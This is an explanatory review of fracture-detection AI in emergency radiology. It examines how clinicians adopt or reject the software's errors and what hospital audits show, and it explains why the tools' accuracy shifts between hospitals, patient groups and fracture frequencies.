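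Radiologists followed about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when it gave a plain answer. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice the AI's mistakes, but this comparison doesn't show that. The reasoning format did better partly because radiologists accepted more of its correct diagnoses, and partly because GPT-4 was right more often, in 80% of cases instead of 75%.

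The ranked list was clearly worse, with radiologists following its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. Yet the radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so asking them which display they preferred would not have revealed the problem.

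### Reading first and viewing the AI second

NICE and many researchers advise clinicians to read the image before they look at the AI's result. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls AI used this way a "second reader". A "concurrent reader" shows its result while the clinician is reading the image.

Clinicians who read an X-ray before seeing the AI's result have to search the whole image without a box, or the absence of one, influencing where they look. They also form an opinion they can compare with the AI's. But clinicians can easily skip this first reading unless they must also record a diagnosis. In the Danish emergency departments, for example, they can scroll straight to the AI's result.

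Direct evidence that recording a diagnosis first protects against errors is mixed. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants reported 71% of the findings marked by the AI when they saw its output immediately, and 65% when they answered first. Those who answered first then changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. For findings that needed urgent care, the order made little difference (67% and 65%, respectively). The researchers suggest that participants may have put more effort into these diagnoses.

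Order made even less difference in the newer mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. When the AI came second, without heatmaps, radiologists changed their answer to match 33.9% of the altered grades, only slightly less than the share they followed when it came first. The AI-first figure also includes mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, while the AI-second figure is meant to count only correct first answers that they abandoned. Reading unaided first may therefore have protected them even less than the small difference suggests. The researchers still recommend an initial unaided reading, but their comparison gives that advice little support.

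The Leipzig residents also abandoned some correct diagnoses, even though they had to commit to an answer first. Time pressure may make such changes more common. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports a pathology experiment in which participants moved towards the AI's predictions regardless of how accurate the system was, and moved further when short of time.

Reading the image before seeing the AI's output can also take longer. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of studies on lung CT scans, found that AI shortened reading time when its output appeared with the scan and lengthened it when the output appeared after a first reading. In the two studies that compared the approaches, sensitivity was about 2 percentage points higher when the output came second. Fogliato and colleagues found no such delay. Their participants averaged 189 seconds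 per image when they answered first and 191 when they did not. A wrist X-ray takes much less time to search than a chest CT scan, so the delay in an emergency department would probably be small. But clinicians who always read the whole image first would lose most of the time that AI might otherwise save.

Another possible drawback is that advice arrives too late to help. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a first idea of the diagnosis, but made little difference afterwards.

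### What a recorded first reading reveals

Recording a clinician's first reading, before they see the AI's output, has a clearer benefit for measurement. Ordinary departments don't have this unaided reading. With it, once the definitive report arrives, a hospital can tell whether the clinician took an error from the AI or had already made the same error without it.

Researchers already use this method elsewhere. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), radiologists diagnosed 75 prostate MRI cases, saw the AI's prediction for each and then made a final decision. Recording confidence as well can reveal influence that doesn't change the diagnosis. Some residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* kept their grade for a mammogram after seeing the AI's output but changed how confident they were. They said this was mainly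 because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

These measurements would apply only to clinicians who record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result, since those who see it immediately may behave differently. Busy clinicians might also rush their first diagnosis because they know the AI's result is coming. Some absorbed errors would then look like shared errors, and the AI would seem to correct mistakes that a careful clinician would not have made.

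### Rejecting errors without losing corrections

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's seems to make clinicians less likely to adopt its errors, but also less likely to accept its useful corrections. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, on the findings with the most reliable reference standard, when the AI was wrong, participants were right 66% of the time if they had answered first and 62% if they had not. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time if they had answered first and 96% if they had not.

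Taken at face value, answering first gains 4 percentage points when the AI is wrong and loses 2 when it is right. It would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. With an AI that is wrong in 13% of cases, as in Leipzig, accuracy would fall by about 1.2 points:

(0.13 × 4) − (0.87 × 2) = −1.2

The differences behind this calculation are small enough to be due to chance. The calculation also gives every mistake the same weight, whereas a hospital might accept a few more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed hip fractures. Still, the calculation shows why a measure that helps clinicians resist the AI's errors may not be worthwhile when the AI is usually right.

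Some radiologists already rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, which can make agreement between the two seem more convincing than it is. A measure that only makes clinicians more sceptical would worsen the first problem without fixing the second.

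Boxes and heatmaps are more promising because they could help clinicians tell right results from wrong ones. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists followed fewer wrong results when boxes were added, and found more cancers when the AI was right. But in the experiment with 220 physicians, boxes improved accuracy only when the advice was right. A better test would randomly assign emergency clinicians to different displays of the same fracture software and have some record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result. It would report the absorption rate and the correction rate for each display.

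## What happens when hospitals use the tools routinely

Hospitals that introduce fracture-detection AI have mostly struggled to measure any benefit from it. Studies in Budapest, Denmark, Milan, Leipzig and Poitiers compared emergency work with and without the software, and only the one in Poitiers found a clear drop in errors. In Budapest, radiologists had access to the AI's results, but their reports still omitted 57 fractures it had marked, so they probably ignored it often. A hospital can also see no change because results arrive too late, or because clinicians adopt about as many of the AI's errors as its corrections. Comparing totals from before and after the AI's arrival can't show which of these explanations applies.

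### The Budapest audit

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compares two short periods at Semmelweis University in Budapest. For 16 days in November 2023, radiologists reported emergency X-rays without AI, and the researchers later ran BoneView on the same images. For 13 days in February 2024, radiologists could choose to open BoneView's result while writing a report. A resident read each X-ray first and a specialist then checked the report, so the audit covers radiologists' reports, not first-line clinicians' decisions.

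The researchers counted each fracture as a separate case and each examination without a fracture as one case, which gave 1,174 cases in November and 1,143 in February. They treated BoneView's doubtful results as fractures. A single radiologist with nine years' experience of bone and joint imaging, working without any clinical information, set the reference standard.

| Sensitivity / specificity | November, no access to AI | February, optional access |
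|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 89.1% / 96.2% | 89.9% / 96.7% |
| AI alone | 87.8% / 94.0% | 93.5% / 94.6% |

The radiologists' sensitivity rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. But the audit doesn't rule out a useful benefit, because its results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 4. FRACT-AI found a gain of 4 points.

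The radiologists did better when the researchers counted patients rather than individual fractures. In February they reported at least one fracture in 95.1% of the 405 patients who had one, almost the same as the AI's 95.6%. They reported no fracture in the other 20 or so patients. Since the radiologists missed 57 fractures in total, many of these must have been a second or third break in someone whose main injury they had reported. These patients still get treatment, though perhaps not for every broken bone.

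### Who was right when they disagreed

The audit doesn't report how often the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed, but its totals are enough to calculate this. Each case has only two possible answers, so one of them was right in every disagreement. In November they disagreed in 182 cases, and the radiologists were right in 20 more cases overall than the AI (1,085 and 1,065). The radiologists must therefore have been right in 101 of the disagreements and the AI in 81. The same calculation for February gives the second column.

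| | November, no access to AI | February, optional access |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 182 | 144 |
| Radiologist right | 101 (55%) | 68 (47%) |
| AI right | 81 (45%) | 76 (53%) |
| Both wrong on the same case | 8 | 0 |
| Fractures marked by the AI but not reported | 63 of 545 | 57 of 530 |

The share of disagreements with the AI in which radiologists were right fell from 55% to 47%, although that drop could be due to chance. If they had checked every AI result, accepting the correct marks and rejecting the wrong ones, they would have been right in most of the disagreements that remained.

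The last row is stronger evidence of under-reliance. The radiologists left out 12% of the fractures the AI found in November, when they could not see its marks, and 11% in February, when they could.

In February the AI marked 88 places where the radiologists reported no fracture, and 57 of these (65%) were real fractures. The radiologists reported 56 fractures that the AI had not marked, and 37 of these (66%) were real. A fracture identified by only one of them was usually real, so radiologists would have done well to look again at every AI mark they disagreed with, but not to drop a fracture just because the AI had missed it.

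The researchers suggest that AI made diagnosis more consistent, because disagreements between radiologists and the AI fell from 182 to 144. Most of that drop came from the AI making fewer mistakes. Cases where only the AI was wrong fell from 101 to 68, while cases where only the radiologist was wrong fell from 81 to 76.

### How far to trust the Budapest figures

The November figures make it even harder to believe that radiologists shared none of the AI's 68 errors in February. In November, when the AI could not have influenced them, radiologists made the same mistake in 8 of the AI's 109 errors. At that rate, they would have shared about 5 of the February errors by coincidence, and seeing a wrong result should not make a radiologist less likely to repeat it.

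The most likely cause is the reference standard, which an expert refined by reviewing the disagreements. The first look sometimes caught a fracture that the radiologist and the AI had both missed. The paper shows a small chip fracture in a 41-year-old woman's wrist that both had missed, though it doesn't specify the period. Because only one person set the standard, nobody knows how many other fractures went unnoticed.

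A second reason for caution is that the AI's own sensitivity rose from 87.8% to 93.5% between the two periods, too large a change to put down to chance. Giving radiologists access to the AI's output doesn't change that output, though the researchers take the rise as a sign that the AI became more effective in routine use. The fractures in February may have been easier to see, or the expert may have judged them differently. If they were easier to see, the radiologists should have found more of them even without help, so their flat result could hide a small decline in their performance.

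Some of the AI's errors were also miscounts. In one patient who had fallen off a bicycle, BoneView drew a single box around two breaks just below the knee, one in the shin bone and one in the thinner bone beside it. The researchers classed this as a failure to tell two fractures apart. A radiologist who looks inside that box will see both breaks, so catching such an error takes little independence from the AI.

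The main limitation is that nobody recorded which radiologists opened the AI's results. They may have seen and rejected the AI's marks on some of the 57 unreported fractures and never looked at its marks on others. The 68 AI errors that the radiologists avoided aren't evidence that they can resist a wrong result, because they may never have seen those results.

### Treatment changes in Denmark

The Danish audit by Jul and colleagues measured how often specialists at the weekday conference gave a patient a new treatment plan, which is closer to what patients experience. It compared the same month in each of three years.

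| | AI available | Patients reviewed | New treatment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Never | 1,493 | 115 (7.7%) |
| February 2024 | 3 p.m. to 8 a.m. | 1,268 | 106 (8.4%) |
| February 2025 | Always | 1,282 | 109 (8.5%) |

If nothing had really changed, chance would produce differences at least this large 71% of the time (p = 0.71). Assuming the patients were similar in each year, AI is unlikely to have cut treatment changes by more than about a sixth.

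AI could still have prevented many missed fractures. The conference also changes plans when the first clinician found the fracture but chose the wrong treatment, and the records don't include the reason for each change. If missed fractures had caused a quarter of the changes and AI had prevented half of those, the total would have fallen by only an eighth, which an audit of this size could easily fail to detect.

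The researchers could not tell whether clinicians had used the AI for any particular patient, but their survey suggests that clinicians often did not use it. Of a possible 86 staff, 56 replied. Of those, 38 read X-rays every day, but only 17 used the AI every day and another 22 used it weekly. The most common reason for not using it was that results arrived late. Fourteen people said they didn't trust the output, and five said they were already sure of their diagnosis.

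The average delay of 8 minutes matters most for patients with arm injuries, who often go through a fast track at these departments. A clinician may decide on treatment or ask a senior colleague before the AI's result appears. Fewer than half of the respondents (24) thought the tool saved them time.

Most of them, 46, still preferred having it to working without it. But negative results reassured them much less than positive ones, and 21 disagreed that a negative result made them more confident. Jul and colleagues find this surprising, because makers usually design such software to accept some false alarms so that it misses fewer fractures. In an ordinary department, its negative results should therefore be right more often than its positive ones, as in the earlier example of 100 patients.

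The clinicians' caution still makes sense, because a missed fracture is harder to catch than a false alarm. Their caution protects patients if it leads them to keep searching X-rays that the AI has left unmarked.

### Night shifts in Milan and Leipzig

AI should help most when no radiologist is in the building. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026) tested this at an orthopaedic hospital in Milan, where orthopaedic surgeons read X-rays alone at night and a radiologist checks them in the morning. If the radiologist disagrees, staff enter the patient in a register and can call them back.

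The hospital recalled 31 of 13,813 patients (0.22%) in the five months before it introduced BoneView and 27 of 14,842 (0.18%) in the five months afterwards. Missed fractures fell from 16 to 13. With so few cases, the true effect on missed fractures could be anything from a fall of about 60% to a rise of more than 50%. The study would have needed roughly 40,000 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving.

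Missed fractures led to a change of treatment for nine patients before the hospital introduced the AI and seven afterwards, and none needed surgery. (The paper gives these rates as 0.0006% and 0.0005%, but they are about 0.07% and 0.05%.) The paper acknowledges that the study was too small and attributes the low numbers to the surgeons, who had between 5 and 30 years' experience in trauma care, worked at a specialist centre, and examined the patients themselves. An AI has little to add where clinicians make so few mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about its value in a department staffed by junior doctors.

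The AI could also have affected the count, because the morning radiologist saw its marks. If a negative result wrongly reassured both the surgeon and the radiologist, the register would show no error. A mark could also raise the count. No patients came back for extra X-rays in the first period, but three did in the second because the radiologist had doubts about a place that the AI had marked. These recalls count against the AI in the totals, although an extra X-ray may have been good care.

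A Leipzig team made Milvue's software available every second day from April to September 2025, to avoid comparing different seasons (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*). The readers were junior paediatric surgery residents working out of hours, with three months' to four years' experience. At least two paediatric radiologists reviewed the X-rays the next day.

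| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 405 | 262 |
| Diagnosis corrected the next day | 35 (8.6%) | 15 (5.7%) |
| Treatment changed substantially | 8 (2.0%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Resident called a senior colleague | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Median time in the department | 2.3 hours | 2.4 hours |

Corrections were a third less common with AI, but the true effect could be anywhere from a 63% fall to a 19% rise. Deffaa and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of no effect, but they doubt that a larger study at a hospital like theirs would be worth the effort because they expect the benefit to be small.

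That seems too pessimistic. The observed difference is one fewer correction for every 34 children. If it is real, a study with about 1,200 children in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The hospital saw 1,515 eligible children in six months, although fewer than half of the families took part.

The residents may also have missed some of the AI's benefit. They were right in 93.9% of cases on the days with AI, while the software alone was right in 95.1% of all cases. The groups were uneven partly because server and network faults disabled the AI on about 16 days, which the researchers counted as days without it. Clinicians may not have AI when they need it, even if their hospital plans to provide it.

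### Two studies that found an improvement

In *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs*, the study at the Charité hospital in Berlin described earlier, two residents added 25 fractures to their first diagnoses after seeing the AI's results. Almost all the gain was in fractures the researchers classed as not obvious. Sensitivity for these rose from 71.5% to 83.3%. Sensitivity for obvious fractures was already 98.3% and rose to 99.4%.

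The totals also show that the residents accepted at least 45% of the AI's correct advice on fractures they had missed. On their own, they missed 56 of the 367 fractures, and the 45% figure assumes that the AI marked all 56. It must have missed some of them, so the true rate was higher.

Radiologists in Berlin and Budapest used different versions of BoneView. The Berlin residents had to look at every result, while those in Budapest could choose whether to. This could explain why only the Berlin study found a gain. Another possible explanation is that the Berlin study measured residents' preliminary reports, while the Budapest study measured reports that a specialist had already checked. If the specialist would have found the same fractures without the AI, its help would not show up in the final report, even though it might have spared patients a wait.

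The Berlin study did not measure whether patients got better treatment. Its reference standard probably also missed some fractures. The researchers had a further scan, usually CT or MRI, for 149 examinations. These scans corrected the senior radiologist's final report nine times, revealing seven fractures. The other thousand or so examinations had no further scan.

Emergency physicians in Poitiers improved after their hospital adopted BoneView, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence Software for Limb Radiographic Fracture Recognition* (Herpe, Nelken and colleagues, 2024). The study compared their diagnoses with those of radiologists in the first half of 2020, before the hospital had the software, and in the first half of 2021, when it did. Disagreements fell from 118 of 1,780 patients (6.6%) to 98 of 1,940 (5.1%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The 17%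 fall given in the paper is in the number of disagreements, while the rate fell by 24%.

Treatment-relevant disagreements fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 patients after the AI was introduced. The drop could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the AI prevented only harmless mistakes. Herpe and colleagues conclude that the AI had no significant effect on these disagreements because they made up 55% of all disagreements before and 54% after. But that share would stay the same if the AI prevented serious and trivial errors equally well, so it doesn't show whether serious errors became less common.

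Conditions in Poitiers favoured the AI. Its result appeared on the emergency physicians' own screens in less than a minute, whereas clinicians in Denmark waited at least six minutes. Staff in Poitiers also had two hours of training before the second period began.

However, the radiologists in Poitiers also had the AI in the second period. If a physician and a radiologist both accepted the same wrong result, the researchers would have counted an agreement. A CT scan might have exposed such an error, but the study excluded patients who had one after the X-ray. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from physicians and radiologists following the same software.

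### Why correct results go unused

Danish clinicians worked without the AI because of slow delivery, distrust and confidence in their own readings. False alarms can add to the distrust. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that looks for bleeding in the head, neuroradiologists were more likely than other radiologists to say that the time spent checking false alarms outweighed the benefits. The difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons made.

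Clinicians use some results and not others, depending on what they believe about the software. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* found a normal result useful because it let them discharge patients sooner. When the AI flagged an X-ray as abnormal, some preferred to wait for the radiologist because they thought the software flagged too many. The Danish clinicians, by contrast, tended to trust positive results more than negative ones.

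A hospital can also make the AI's result hard to ignore. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) follows the introduction of BoneView at Vestre Viken, a group of Norwegian hospitals. Radiographers there look at the AI's result right after taking an X-ray. They send patients with a positive result to orthopaedics and most patients with a negative result home. Doubtful cases go to a radiologist. Radiologists read all the X-rays the next day.

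In the first six months, 1,500 patients went straight home instead of waiting, often for hours, for a radiologist. But if the AI misses a fracture and the radiographer doesn't notice, the patient goes untreated until the hospital calls them back. The hospitals accepted this risk because they judged a day's delay to be a small harm. Some staff worried about relying too much on the AI and losing trust in their own assessment, and radiographers wanted more training for their new role. Severinsen and colleagues studied waiting times, workflow and staff attitudes, so their results don't show how many fractures both the AI and the radiographer missed.

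### How opposite problems produce the same total

Suppose that 1,000 patients with a fracture come to a department whose clinicians find 900 of the fractures on their own. The AI marks 50 of the 100 that they miss, but fails to mark 100 of the 900 that they find. The department can then end up with the same total in three ways:

| What happens to the AI's results | Missed fractures corrected | Found fractures lost | Fractures found |
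|---|---|---|---|
| They arrive after the clinician has decided | 0 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 900 |
| Clinicians see them but keep their own diagnosis | 0 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 900 |
| Clinicians often follow them, right or wrong | 25 of 50 | 25 of 100 | 900 |

The AI makes no difference when its results arrive late or clinicians disregard them. When clinicians often follow them, it helps 25 patients and harms 25 others. These situations look the same in an audit that counts 900 fractures both before and after the AI arrived, but each needs a different remedy. Faster results would help a department that gets them too late, but not one where clinicians see them and disregard them. Urging clinicians to trust the AI more could help those who disregard it, but those who already follow it too readily would adopt more of its errors as well as its corrections.

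Clinicians in the same department probably use the tool differently. A confident surgeon may never open the result, while a new doctor on the same shift accepts whatever it shows. Even if neither changes their habits, better outcomes for some patients can also cancel out worse outcomes for others.

Recording when each result arrived, when the clinician opened it and when they made their decision would show which results were late or unopened. Telling disregard apart from over-reliance also requires a record of the clinician's diagnosis before they saw the AI result, which only the Berlin study kept. Randomisation, as in the SAMURAI-Fracture trial planned by Novak and colleagues, makes the groups with and without AI comparable. But without these records, an unchanged total would be just as ambiguous in a randomised trial.

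For now, the unreported marks in Budapest suggest that clinicians there most likely disregarded the results or didn't open them, and the delays in Denmark suggest that many results came too late. Neither audit can rule out some over-reliance as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly concludes that, in medical AI generally, experiments show wrong results can mislead clinicians, but existing studies don't establish how often this harms patients in routine practice.

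## Why accuracy changes between hospitals and patient groups

A fracture-detection tool that works well at one hospital can miss far more fractures at another, and staff there may have no sign of it. One model found 95.5% of hip fractures in Adelaide but only 75.0% at Stanford, where it raised no false alarms. Accuracy can change because patients have different injuries, because the images look different, or because the cut-off for marking a fracture is no longer suitable. A model may also have learned to recognise something about its original hospital instead of the bone. Even without these problems, a marked fracture is less likely to be real where fractures are rarer. No study appears to have measured whether clinicians rely less on a fracture tool after its accuracy drops.

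Researchers look for such changes through external validation, which means testing a tool on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

### Clues from the hospital instead of the bone

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a model on hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Of these X-rays, 3% showed a fracture. The model predicted fractures moderately well, with an AUC of 0.78. But the same image features could be used to predict which scanner had taken the X-ray (AUC 1.00) and, less reliably, whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority (AUC 0.79).

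Details of a patient's care, such as the scanner and the department, help to predict fractures because hospitals don't assign patients to scanners at random. A hospital might send people who have just fallen to one X-ray room and outpatients with long-standing hip pain to another. A model could then learn that images from the first room often show a fracture without learning what a fracture looks like. In New York, the details of care alone predicted fractures better (AUC 0.89) than the image did.

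To find out how much the model depended on these clues, the researchers paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, over several rounds, matching the two patients more closely each time.

| What the paired patients had in common | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department and other details of care | 0.52 |

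With everything matched, the model did no better than guessing. Matching on age and sex alone would not have exposed the problem.

The Adelaide hip model's AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching in the same test, although the researchers had fewer details to match on. The model was trained on more than eight times as many fractures as the New York model, and it first cropped each image to the hip joint, which removes the edges where signs of which hospital took the image may appear. The New York researchers kept their model simple so they could compare many models quickly. Its failure shows what can go wrong, but not how often commercial products fail in this way.

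These clues can also lead clinicians to count the same evidence twice. A doctor who knows that a patient is 85 and has just fallen may treat the AI's mark as new evidence from the bone, even though it partly reflects the patient's age and fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a clinician who combines the AI's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that used both. The loss was small, but Agarwal and colleagues found that real radiologists make the same mistake, and they would not see the overlap on the screen.

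### A cut-off that no longer fits

The Adelaide model had a different weakness. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's AUC was 0.994 on 400 hip X-rays from Adelaide, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. Its AUC was still 0.980 on 81 X-rays from Stanford, but the researchers had chosen the cut-off for a positive result, 0.62, before the Stanford test.

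| Hospital | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide | 0.62 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Stanford | 0.62 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Stanford | 0.0001 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

At Stanford, the model still tended to give broken hips higher scores than unbroken ones, which is all that the AUC measures. But many of the scores were much lower than in Adelaide, so 10 of the 40 fractures fell below the cut-off. The researchers judged that this would make the system unusable there. Although the Stanford set was small, a drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

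Lowering the cut-off to 0.0001 recovered nearly all the fractures but caused five false alarms among 41 unbroken hips. However, the researchers picked that value after seeing the Stanford results, so it might work less well on new patients. The researchers don't establish why the scores fell.

Cut-offs also explain much of the apparent variation between commercial products. In the Zurich comparison by Altmann-Schneider and colleagues, the sensitivity of three products for children's elbow fractures ranged from 72.8% to 91.6%, but the lowest figure comes from counting RBfracture's doubtful results as negative. If doubtful results count as fractures, the range is 87.5% to 91.6%.

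The chance that a doubtful result is a fracture can also differ between patient groups. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* (Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues, 2026) tested Milvue's software on 539 patients aged 60 or over at two Danish emergency departments. Sensitivity was 97.4% and specificity 86.5%, but these figures exclude 52 patients with doubtful results, only two of whom had a broken hip. Counting all 52 results as positive would lower specificity to about 74%. In the Zurich study of children's elbows, 12 of the 64 doubtful results from Milvue's software were fractures. A clinician who had learned to dismiss doubtful results on older patients' hips would therefore miss more fractures by doing the same with children's elbows.

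### Different injuries and different bones

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also had a radiologist examine every error that their model made on the 400 Adelaide X-rays. The overall error rate was 2.5%, but it was 50% among six patients with badly deformed joints or Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal structure of bone. Six patients are too few to give a reliable rate, but they made up only 1.5% of the test set, so even a 50% error rate among them barely affected the average. A hospital with many such patients could get much worse results than the published figures suggest, as the study of Milvue's software in children with brittle bones showed.

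The model also missed one hip fracture with widely separated pieces that a person would probably have spotted easily. Clinicians who expect AI to fail on the same images they find difficult may not think to check for an error like this.

Results for one neck-fracture product differ greatly between studies. AuntMinnie's *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?* reports that in a 2021 study by Voter and colleagues, the software found only 54.9% of neck fractures on CT scans (about 67 of 122), with a specificity of 94.1%. *SpineMAE*, a paper on a newer neck model, identifies the product as Aidoc's and lists a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 97% from a study by Small and colleagues. A conference abstract from the American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS, 2024) gives a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 98.9%.

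Voter and colleagues found no link between the software's accuracy and the scanner, where the patient was scanned or the reason for the scan. Its sensitivity did vary with the patient's age and the type of fracture, and old fractures were especially common among those it missed. The 2024 study counted only new fractures and treated a mark on an old one as a false alarm. Ignoring old fractures would therefore lower a program's score in the first study and raise it in the second. Some of the 28-point gap in sensitivity may come from this difference in scoring, and the software may also have changed between the studies.

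The choice of cases probably explains much of a similar gap in children. Ziegner and colleagues in Leipzig tested RBfracture on 25 fractures of the radial condyle, on the outer side of the elbow, where a missed break can disturb the joint's growth. The software found 68% of them (95% confidence interval 46% to 85%), while the three products tested in Zurich found between 89% and 95% of such fractures. But the Leipzig team excluded fractures displaced by 3 millimetres or more, so the remaining ones were harder to see. They also used an older version of RBfracture than the Zurich researchers did.

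The type of fracture can matter even within one joint. All three products tested in Zurich found more than 98% of complete breaks just above the elbow. When the bone there had only buckled, RBfracture found 57.7%, and only BoneView found more than 90%. Yet BoneView detected a displaced pad of fat behind the elbow, which may be the only visible evidence of a fracture, in just 40.6% of the X-rays that showed one. Two children's hospitals could therefore get different results from the same product if one treats more buckle fractures.

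### Equipment and image quality

There is little evidence that differences between scanners explain drops in accuracy. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (Sung, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found no difference in accuracy between scanner makers, and neither did Voter and colleagues. Sung, Chang and colleagues tested CINA-CSpine, a neck CT product, on 328 patients, using scans from 36 scanner models. The scans came from two companies that read images remotely, one American and one French, and from a university hospital in California.

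The software found 90.3% of fractures, with a specificity of 91.9%. In its maker's earlier test, these figures were 88.4% and 92.7%, so there was no sign of a drop. Accuracy did not differ clearly between age groups or sources, although the Californian hospital supplied only patients with fractures, so specificity could not be calculated there.

This is the best evidence here that a dedicated product can stay accurate on varied scans, but the test was easier than routine work in several ways. The researchers excluded patients with metal in the neck, scans with thick slices and images of very poor quality. They did not count compression fractures, in which a vertebra collapses, because the product isn't meant to find them. The training scans also came from American and French centres. The researchers say the software had not been trained on the test scans, but they don't say whether it had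 been trained on other scans from the same hospitals. Some of the researchers worked for Avicenna.AI, which makes the product.

Poor image quality caused some of the software's errors. Of the 15 fractures that the software missed, three were in scans with severe streaks or blurring from movement. It also wrongly flagged three scans because of similar faults.

The area an X-ray covers may also affect accuracy. In Zurich, BoneView detected 91.9% of buckle fractures near the top of the radius on elbow X-rays, but 80.8% on forearm X-rays, which show the same part of the bone. Each group had only about 30 of these fractures, so the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, the software could miss more of these fractures when a nurse requests a forearm X-ray instead of an elbow X-ray.

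### A general-purpose model

General-purpose AI models can also read X-rays, but their results are weak evidence of how well dedicated fracture software works. In *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma*, Erginoğlu, Ülgen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on the X-rays of 1,136 patients in Ankara. Newer models have since replaced ChatGPT-5, which dates from 2025. OpenAI had not trained it specifically to find fractures, and it is not approved as a medical device. The researchers told it which body part each image showed, and it had to answer whether there was a fracture or say that it was uncertain.

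The model detected 424 of the fractures that specialists identified and missed 184. Most of the missed fractures were undisplaced, meaning that the broken parts were still in line, but 32 needed surgery. The paper reports a sensitivity of 76.9%, but its own counts imply about 70%, along with 144 false alarms.

These patients had already been referred to orthopaedics, and more than half had a fracture, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the other studies. The model also didn't draw a box around suspected fractures, so a clinician would have no marked spot to check. On ankles it missed 56 fractures and raised no false alarms, so a clinician who checked only its positive ankle results would have found no errors.

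### How fracture frequency changes the meaning of a mark

When a model marks a fracture on an X-ray, the chance that it is right depends on how common fractures are among the patients, and the effect can be large. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month test of a rib-fracture model on chest X-rays from a Taipei emergency department. Of the X-rays the model marked there, 24.2% showed a fracture, compared with 96.6% in the researchers' earlier test set.

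Almost every X-ray in the test set showed a fracture (257 of 262), so nearly any mark would be right. (That leaves five X-rays without a fracture, but the paper reports eight false alarms, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.) But only 2.8% of the department's patients had a rib fracture, and it also took chest X-rays of patients with other complaints, such as abdominal pain.

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value, or the share of marks that are right, for any frequency of fractures:

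positive predictive value = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ [(sensitivity × frequency) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)]

In the department, the model's sensitivity was 74.5% and its specificity 93.3%. At a frequency of 2.8%, this gives:

(0.745 × 0.028) ÷ [(0.745 × 0.028) + (0.067 × 0.972)] = 24%

Of 1,000 patients, 28 have a fracture and the model marks 21 of them. It also marks 65 of the 972 who have none, so only 21 of its 86 marks are right. Working backward from the sensitivity, specificity and predictive value gives a fracture rate of about 2.8%, which matches the radiologists' count of 589 in 20,908 visits.

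Now suppose that 46% of patients had a fracture, as in the Leipzig study of children's limbs:

(0.745 × 0.46) ÷ [(0.745 × 0.46) + (0.067 × 0.54)] = 90%

| Patients with a fracture | Marks that are right | Unmarked patients who have a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 24% | 0.8%, or 1 in 130 |
| 46% | 90% | 19%, or 1 in 5 |

The AI's marks are more reliable in the second department, and its negative results are much less reliable. A doctor could reasonably have learned in the first department to ignore most marks and trust negative results, but both habits would be dangerous in the second.

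The same calculation applies to the neck CT validation, where nearly half of the patients had a fracture and 90.9% of the software's positive results were right. If only 4.3% of patients had a fracture, as in the 2024 study of Aidoc's product, about a third of the positive results would be right. This share can also vary widely within one hospital. In Leipzig, 92% of RBfracture's positive results on wrists were right but only 47% of those on ankles, mainly because far fewer of the ankles were broken.

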